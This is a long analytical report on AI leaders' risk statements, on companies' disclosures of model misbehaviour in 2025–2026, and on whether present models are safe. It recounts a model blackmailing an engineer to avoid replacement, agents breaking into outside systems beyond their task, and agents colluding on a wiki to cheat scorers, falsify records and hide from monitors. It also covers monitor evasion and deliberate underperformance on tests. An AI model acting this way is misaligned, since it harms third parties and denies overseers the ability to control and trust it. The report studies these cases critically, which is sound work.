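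Lovely doesn't claim his collection is complete, and he asks readers to send him what he missed. His entries on Satya Nadella show that a single quotation can give the wrong idea of an executive's views. In June 2023, Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Four months earlier, he had told CBS that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that the answer was to begin with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge.

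*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) used stricter rules. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 executives and investors, found 32 op-eds, blog posts and book chapters they had published since 2017, and selected 14 pieces by those who had written most on the subject. He coded individual sentences and adjusted the totals for the length of each text. The writers' most common response to a concern about AI was to acknowledge it, but often only as a preamble to proposing more technology. His codes don't record whether the concern was misaligned AI, unemployment or something else.

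Pérez-Urbina left out most spoken material because it is long and hard to analyze. This excluded Hassabis and Musk, neither of whom had published a text that met his rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, interviews are where DeepMind's leaders discuss extreme risks. A study of written texts would therefore give the impression that Hassabis doesn't discuss these risks, when he often does.

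### Ten statements, coded

As an example of coding such statements by hand, the table applies the four questions (who acts, whose model, when and how bad) to ten statements by ten leaders. The statements by Nadella, Pichai, Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg come from Lovely, and those by Hassabis, Musk and Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, come from the Future of Life Institute. The other two are Altman's remark to bankers at the Federal Reserve and Pachocki's account of the Hugging Face break-in.

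| Speaker and date | Statement | AI or person? | Whose model? | Present or future? | How bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella, February 2023 | "Runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem" | AI | Nobody's in particular | Future, if ever | He doesn't say; the question was about "lights out for humanity" |
| Pichai, April 2023 | "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing" | Unclear | Humanity's | Future | Unclear |
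| Amodei, October 2023 | A 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | Both, among other causes | Nobody's in particular | Future | Catastrophic |
| Huang, November 2023 | "All it's doing is processing data" | Neither | AI in general | Neither | No danger |
| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | Nothing in the next year will be "in the ballpark" of existential risks | He doesn't say | Meta's and others' | Not within a year | Existential, but not yet |
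| Hassabis, 2025 | AI is dual-use, like nuclear energy, and "could also be terribly destructive" | A person, by implication | Nobody's in particular | He doesn't say | Very bad, without details |
| Altman, July 2025 | Models might "accidentally take over the world" as people come to rely on them | AI, without rebelling | OpenAI's, in a later version | Future | Lasting loss of human power |
| Mensch, February 2026 | Such warnings are often "distraction tactics"; the real near-term risk is influence on opinions and votes | Unclear | He doesn't say | Near future | Serious, but short of extinction |
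| Musk, spring 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | AI, at least grammatically | Nobody's in particular | Future | Extinction |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | OpenAI's agents overstepped their task in a break-in | AI | OpenAI's | Present | A break-in |

Several of these answers are debatable. A coder who read only Pichai's words would record loss of control, because they sound like a plain warning about it. But the CBS program followed them with a voice-over explaining that he meant control over disinformation and fake images, and a coder who trusted that explanation would probably record misuse.

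Whether Hassabis counts as naming misaligned AI depends on the interview. In one, he compared AI with nuclear energy as a dual-use technology, meaning one that people can use for good or harm, which points to misuse. In another interview cited under the same year, he called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous", which would count as misaligned AI.

Under a strict rule, only one of the ten executives, Amodei, names misaligned AI as a catastrophic risk. The rule requires the speaker to say both that the AI itself goes wrong and that the result is catastrophic. Amodei meets it because he lists "something going wrong with the model itself" among the causes behind his estimate. Musk doesn't meet it because he doesn't specify whether anyone orders the killing, and Altman doesn't because the takeover he describes involves no unwanted aim.

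A looser rule would count any statement that describes AI acting or people losing control, as long as the speaker or interviewer also mentions a catastrophe. Nadella, Pichai, Altman and Musk would then count too, if humanity's loss of control is considered catastrophic in itself. Of the same ten statements, 10% count under the stricter rule and 50% under the looser one, and both rules are defensible.

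Neither figure measures how often executives talk this way. The ten statements illustrate different answers and difficulties, and most come from collections compiled by people already looking for remarks about extreme risk. Nobody compiles the product launches at which no one mentions danger. Suppose two executives each warn about misaligned AI in twelve interviews a year, but one gives 15 interviews and the other gives 400. They would look equally worried in a list of warnings, even though the first raises the subject in most interviews and the second rarely does.

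### What a proper count would need

A proper count would start with every interview, speech, hearing, essay and post by a fixed list of people between two dates, or a random sample of that material. Collecting it is probably the hardest part. Pichai's remark, for instance, came from a paywalled extra to the main program.

A researcher could reduce the work by studying a single venue. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast to study disagreements about AI risk, partly because the same host raises similar themes with different guests. Bezos, Hassabis and Pichai have all appeared on the podcast. Using one podcast removes some of the differences between interviewers, but the host still chooses the guests, and a long podcast is very different from a Senate hearing.

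The researcher would also have to set the coding rules before reading the statements, including whether the interviewer's question counts as part of the answer and whether a denial counts as discussing the risk. It would help to record who raised the subject, since Nadella was answering a question about the end of humanity and might never have mentioned runaway AI otherwise.

The count also needs a denominator, such as appearances, questions or words. Pérez-Urbina calculated his scores per thousand words. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of US companies' annual filings, used sentences. It started with 495 sentences about AI from 50 companies and kept the 444 that were about risk. With that total, one can at least calculate what share of the risk sentences concerns each danger.

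Finally, two people should code the statements separately and report how often they agree. In the study by De and colleagues, two of the researchers tested and refined the codes on the same documents, but one person then coded the full set. Saeri and colleagues had a language model do the first pass and people check it, which could make thousands of interviews manageable. Counting executives' statements by type of risk now looks tedious but feasible, and it would settle some disputes that people currently argue by exchanging quotations.

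Even a careful count of statements could mislead, because it gives brief and detailed statements equal weight. Amodei's signature on the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023 counts the same as his long 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, which set out causes, scenarios and remedies. Counting words instead could give a single essay more weight than a year of another executive's interviews.

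Searching for alarming words doesn't solve this either. A search for "extinction" would include everyone who signed the 2023 statement, whatever risk they had in mind, but would miss Altman's remarks about an accidental takeover and Pachocki's account of the break-in.

Quotes repeated by other people can also inflate the total. Altman said "lights out for all of us" in January 2023, but the quote appears in Lovely's compilation and again in the institute's 2026 index. Anyone counting press mentions would conclude he had been saying it for three years.

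## How companies describe misbehavior found in their own models

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each reported misbehavior by a model they had trained. Each company had to choose a word for what happened and give a cause. The table compares the cases on the same questions.

| Case | Who made it public first? | How soon? | In what form? | Main term | Cause given | Who spoke? |
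|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: blackmail in a test | Anthropic | With the model's release, May 2025 | System card | Blackmail | The model's conduct in a staged scenario | The company; Amodei in January 2026 |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agent it was | OpenAI followed five days later | Web post, then a technical report | "Security incident", later "misaligned" | Reduced safeguards and a narrow focus on the test; later, several kinds of misalignment | Altman and the company |
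| OpenAI: messages on a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | Weeks after OpenAI learned of it | Post on X | "Misalignment" | Agents using the internet in unintended ways | The company |
| Anthropic: four break-ins | Anthropic | Six days after it found the first three | Web posts, then an alignment assessment | "Operational failure", later "misaligned" | Setup error; later also biased reasoning and recklessness | The company; Amodei in September 2026 |
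| Meta: one break-in | The press | After the press report, in August 2026 | Statement to reporters | "Misconfiguration" | An outside tester's setup error | A spokesperson |
| Google: three break-ins | The press | About seven weeks after Google learned of them | Confirmation of a press report | None reported | An outside tester's setup error | The company |

None of the four companies settled on "bug", though Meta's "misconfiguration" comes close.

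### Blackmail in a staged test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on a new model's tests, limits and risks. In one test, the model was placed in a fictional company, where it read that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic disclosed this behavior voluntarily and called it blackmail.

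The blackmail was easier to admit than the misbehavior disclosed later, because the engineer was fictional and the testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to stay in use. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic publicizes particularly concerning behavior more loudly, and gave the blackmail as his example. He also wrote that other companies' leading models often did the same when Anthropic tested them.

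### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own.

OpenAI (2026) titled its first account *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which mentions the partnership but not the break-in. In the account, OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals, and had also left off the filters it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, but it did not call their behavior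 misaligned and listed alignment only as one of several things to strengthen. Altman also called the event a "security incident" in the statement Fatimah quoted.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in one day after it had connected its agents to the attack, and about ten days after the agents had begun running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. But in late May, eight weeks before the disclosure, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and had found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI acknowledged this on 26 August, and added that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July had not understood what the messages meant. It had disclosed some of this history earlier in August at a security conference, where it described how its agents had compromised one of the company's internal services before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios'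 *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

In its August account, OpenAI also changed its diagnosis, calling the incident a "warning shot" and naming four kinds of misalignment behind it: cheating to score well, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It criticized itself for not running its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

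Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a separate investigation the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. While the attack was growing, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and because they generally tended to help their "peers".

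The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. At least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to trick the scorer rather than a human. Trying to trick the scorer is less alarming than plotting against OpenAI's staff, but the staff rely on the same kind of record to learn what an agent has done.

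The three investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, which left out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, except the basic terms of the arrangement, and it gave feedback on emphasis and tone. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

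Critics objected to the terms of the review. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, as saying that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Peter Wildeford, who studies AI policy, compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages. The findings do not look softened, since few companies would choose to publish that hundreds of their agents had joined an attack that the agents recognized as unethical. The review's narrow scope seems the more serious problem. The investigators were not responsible for checking OpenAI's own report, so the public has only the company's word for much of what happened outside that week.

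### Messages on a German wiki

On 5 September, ten days after the two reports, OpenAI confirmed a previously undisclosed episode in which its agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. They traded tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behavior from human monitors. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, according to Nolan.

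Reuters broke the story. Its reporter Satter wrote that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Nolan adds that unnamed employees told Reuters their executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI then denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, a narrower denial than the accusation, which was about executives.

This time OpenAI immediately used the more damning word, calling the wiki episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier publications. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed the statement in full. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in documents such as system cards, whereas for the Hugging Face incident it had followed a security playbook and told the public the next day.

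How soon OpenAI told the public depended on whether it called an event a security incident or a case of misalignment. Companies have a routine for notifying the victims of a security incident, while a case of misalignment could wait for OpenAI's next research publication. "Misaligned" describes both events more exactly, but OpenAI also used the term to explain why it had stayed silent. The wiki case had victims too. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

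No US law required OpenAI to report the wiki incident, and its obligations in the EU were unclear. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan it had refused to answer.

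OpenAI's statement promised a standard for such disclosures. The company published the standard on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. Outside researchers had already found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorized messages, according to Reuters reports relayed by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Reuters also reported that the agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May.

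### Anthropic revises its diagnosis

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest intrusion dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

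All three incidents happened in exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had set up. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.) It wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It also found it somewhat reassuring that its newest model had stopped once it recognized that a target was real.

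Over the next six weeks Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, still referred to "a failure of operational security" but added two alignment problems. TechSpot called the language "classic corpo-speak", which is a fair description of the phrase, but Anthropic had conceded more than it had in July. On 9 September Anthropic published an alignment assessment that described Claude's actions as misaligned. It named two faults: biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

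The change came from experiments in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the most worrying run and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also restarted the newer model whose decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, and it continued the attack on most of the new attempts. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome might have been luck, and that it should not have made "such strong claims" about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

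Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. On all three points the behavior was milder than that of OpenAI's agents. But the absence of concealment doesn't show that the models gave a faithful account of why they acted as they did. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the incident because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

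The assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. Anthropic came across it while gathering transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its agreement gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate and access to transcripts from outside the incident periods, far more than OpenAI gave its reviewers.

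On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's July explanation does not fit this incident, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for its tests and accidental access could not be blamed. Anthropic left the case out of the September assessment and planned to study it separately.

Amodei (2026) addressed the incidents himself on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", called their conduct misalignment and used it as the starting point for a forecast of much greater damage. He mentioned his own company's models in only one sentence, where he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, "including at Anthropic". The comparison of severity is reasonable, though it comes from a competitor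 of OpenAI. He also wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the break-in as one company's failure, and that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

### Meta and Google confirm what reporters found

Meta's case became public when Mann, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes the spokesperson's explanation from CNN, which began "A misconfiguration by Irregular". In that sentence, the spokesperson attributes the mistake to Irregular, the outside tester, and describes the model only as gaining access to the internet.

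Irregular did not dispute this. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters the problem was the same one Anthropic had just disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". (A sandbox is a closed-off computer environment for tests.) NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give further details of what its model had done once it was out. NPR also noted that the statement came on the day Mark Zuckerberg announced a preview of Muse Code, a coding agent. Although the error in the test was the same, nobody outside Meta can judge without more detail whether its model showed the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Claude.

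Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but did not think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Kerns wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) that the details pointed to human error and that Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered.

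Anthropic also thought at first that a setup error was the main explanation, but changed its mind after six weeks of experiments on the transcripts. Google and Meta may have been right to blame the setup, but they gave the public much less information to check that explanation against.

### Advertising and excuses

Some critics think these disclosures advertise how powerful the models are. Others think they excuse the models by blaming the test. It is hard for a disclosure to do both well, because presenting the break-in as someone's mistake makes the model look less formidable.

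Anthropic reported three break-ins nine days after OpenAI had reported one. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta paraphrased Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." When Google followed, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if break-ins were benchmark scores.

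Mehta's joke does not fit Anthropic's July account very well. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic methods and had found no complex weaknesses, which does little to advertise Claude as a brilliant hacker. But the account ended with a list of ways in which Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, and most of the differences favored Anthropic.

The charge is stronger against OpenAI's first account, in which the company wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart comparing models on long hacking exercises, and encouraged security teams to apply for access and experiment with its models. The invitation had a legitimate purpose, because defenders need to know what such models can do, but it reads oddly in an admission that the same technology had just broken into another company. Hugging Face, the victim, also had something to promote. Clem Delangue, who runs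 it, said in the same post that the incident proved the case for developing AI in the open, which is what his company sells.

Complaints about excuses came from Congress as well as commentators. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), written after Meta's admission, called such "misconfigurations" unacceptable "when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. But some observers, Veiga reports, said that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so the setup would explain much of the misbehavior.

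The companies' own evidence supports part of this. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. People who use the finished products therefore face a much smaller risk than the break-ins alone might suggest.

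A faulty setup cannot explain why models in the same setup behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to join. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warned that uncertainty about its recreation made the lower rate hard to interpret. The gap still suggests that training affects what a model does when a misconfiguration makes harm possible. Developers control that training, so a company that mentions only the misconfiguration leaves out its own role.

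### The cost of publishing

A company accused of advertising or making excuses can reply that it would have looked better if it had said nothing. The public can count only the incidents it hears about. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it kept searching, while a company that never reads its old transcripts has no total to report. Similarly, other companies' models also resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, but many people probably remember the behavior as peculiar to Claude because Anthropic had announced it about Claude.

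Google learned of its break-ins just as OpenAI and Anthropic were in the news for theirs. It may have had other reasons for not disclosing them, but it could see the consequences of disclosure, including letters from lawmakers and headlines about rogue AI.

The reply is strongest for companies that disclose without pressure, as Anthropic did in May 2025 and July 2026. It is weaker for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already published the attack and called in law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, and OpenAI's silence about the wiki made it look worse once Reuters found out. A company that speaks first also gets to choose what to call the event. The terms "security incident" and "operational failure" circulated for several weeks before OpenAI and Anthropic replaced them.

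METR has evidence that the known cases are a small part of the total. Its *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log every such incident and investigate more deeply what drove the agents in the most serious ones. If all of them did so, a company would no longer look worse than its rivals merely for searching its records and publishing what it found.

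## Calling today's products safe and placing the danger in future systems

Many AI leaders warn that models may escape human control, and most of them also sell models. They usually reconcile the two by saying or implying that current models are safe enough to sell and that later ones will be dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg did this in April 2024, Sam Altman in July 2025 with his hypothetical "ChatGPT-7", and the DeepMind Institute in its opening essay of September 2026.

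In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger.

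Leaders can take this position without being evasive, because a model with bad aims can't take over a power grid if it isn't capable enough. But the claim is about particular models, so readers can compare it with the assessments some companies now publish of how dangerous they think those models are.

### The levels that companies publish

Anthropic has rated the risk from its models several times since October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as a practice run. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model that the company released on 3 September.

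| Date | Company and model | Danger | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic, models of summer 2025 | Misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage by the model | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Misalignment | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
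| August 2026 | Anthropic, all current models | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, all current models | AI that automates research | Low |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Critical |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical weapons | High |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | Below High |

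Anthropic estimates how much catastrophic harm to expect with its safeguards in place, while OpenAI's levels describe what a model could do without safeguards. A model could therefore be "Critical" by OpenAI's standard and "low" by Anthropic's. OpenAI explained before the launch that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

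Anthropic reaches its rating by dividing misalignment into three parts: the kind it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part it considers three quantities and adds up the results:

risk = sum of (probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents)

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as a way to keep track of the quantities but doubts that anyone can measure them. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Thezvi is inclined to say "medium" and points out that these words have no strict definitions. The change from "very low" to "low" is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's confidence fell than of a measured rise in risk.

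Anthropic's rating of "current models" also covers Model 2, a more capable model that the company uses heavily for its own work and does not plan to release.

Google's documents more explicitly place the danger in future systems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas, including cybersecurity, in which severe risk "may be most likely to arise from future models". It calls its approach to misalignment "exploratory".

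### The argument in four premises

Executives rarely spell the argument out, but it seems to need four premises.

1. A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI requires capabilities that present models lack.
2. Tests would show when a model acquires them.
3. The change will come slowly enough for companies to react.
4. Safeguards will be ready by then.

If only the first premise is true, a company can defend selling today's model but has little basis for confidence about the next one.

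### What present models cannot do

The best support for the first premise is the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. It found that current systems showed early signs of some relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable loss of control. According to a summary by Inside Privacy, an AI system might escape control if it could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Veiga notes that the report also called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The finding carries weight because outside experts, not the companies, had full discretion over the report's content, and 29 countries nominated members of its advisory panel.

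But the report came out in February, before Mythos Preview, Astra and the summer's break-ins, and OpenAI's system card has newer evidence on two of the three abilities. On long-term plans, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without hints. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours, then took another 12 to adapt it to the official release. On oversight, Astra could sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. But it could not hide long chains of reasoning, and the strictest monitors, which covered everything it did, caught almost all of its attempts at sabotage.

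The report's finding probably still holds for the worst outcomes, such as permanent loss of human control, but with much less room to spare.

A model may also contribute to a catastrophe without having the power to cause one itself. In two of the eight routes to disaster that Anthropic's August report examines, a current model does damage through a later one, either by hiding flaws in code that would help a future misaligned model or by poisoning that model's training data. Today's models help build their successors, so placing the danger entirely in future systems is a little misleading.

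OpenAI used to argue that its models were safe because they could not mount the kind of cyberattack its Critical threshold describes. It has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it says can, and justified the release by saying that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and had stronger safeguards. Only a small group of trusted testers received the most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI now argues that Astra is unlikely to mount such an attack and that the company would probably notice if it did, which is much harder to establish than a lack of ability.

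### Whether tests would show the change

In August, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert judgment, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It slowed the release and tightened security. But the Hugging Face break-in had already involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached only High, one level below Critical.

Some tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic said it was less confident in its judgment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The same problem had affected its February report, which rated the risk from automated research "very low". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the relevant tests. After its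 outside review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. The rating may still have been right, but a survey of 16 employees is not the kind of alarm the second premise requires.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. According to a summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that some already do, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it saw to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on tests deliberately and hide that it was doing so. The company concluded that if the model tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

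Two tests of Astra show how much its behavior can depend on the test setup. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted bait next to very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack systems outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in 55% of cases, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute then put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases it wrote malicious code for software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet use, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

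Anyone who saw only OpenAI's test might have thought the problem was solved. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results and for adding, a few days after the launch, that a zero in one test does not establish reliability elsewhere. The institute's result also has a weakness, because Astra often suspected the environment was simulated and nobody yet knows how much that affected its actions.

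Anthropic's tests had produced evidence of break-ins months before anyone read it. The company did not search its old test runs for break-ins until OpenAI had disclosed its own. After Anthropic reported three, the Office of Rep. Casar asked in a follow-up letter whether it could now affirm that there were no others. There was a fourth.

### How fast the change comes

OpenAI went from a model rated High to one rated Critical within one summer. In 22 exercises in breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once and Astra ten times. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. A jump in scores can exaggerate the change in ability, because a modest improvement can make many exercises of similar difficulty solvable at once. Still, treating the danger as a future problem depends on having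 time to react to each new model, and these two came very close together.

OpenAI did react quickly. Axios reported on 14 August that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release, and the company launched the model about three weeks later. In the meantime, it encrypted the model's files, widened its monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. Three weeks is enough time to encrypt files, but probably not to work out why a model has become harder to monitor, which OpenAI was still investigating when it released Astra.

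Behavior might change suddenly even if capabilities improve gradually. Anthropic raises this concern in its August report, and thezvi explains how it could happen. A model that can tell an escape attempt would fail has little reason to try. A slightly more capable model with the same aims might correctly judge that it would succeed. Its predecessors' clean record would then be very weak evidence that it is safe, because they would have behaved well while misbehaving was pointless. This scenario is speculative, and the agents of the summer hardly fit it, since they misbehaved clumsily and got caught. But it does show why years of safe products would not by themselves prove that the next product is safe.

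### Whether safeguards will be ready

Anthropic itself has cast doubt on the fourth premise. In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, it acknowledged making errors and said they posed no significant danger with a model of that capability, but reflected a standard of rigor "insufficient for more capable future models". It added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. This is an unusually frank version of "safe now, dangerous later", and it implies that the safeguards would not have been ready for future models at the pace Anthropic was then working.

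A safeguard can also be off without the company noticing. Anthropic has filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, they did not run on about 133 million conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The filters guard against misuse, not misalignment, but a company could overlook a gap in either kind of safeguard.

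One of OpenAI's important safeguards has weakened as its models have become more capable. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working notes they write before they answer or act. Astra's notes are shorter than its predecessor's and less likely to contain evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI wrote that if the decline continued in later generations, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behavior. It said it would not accept a decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were aligned, and promised to say more in the coming months.

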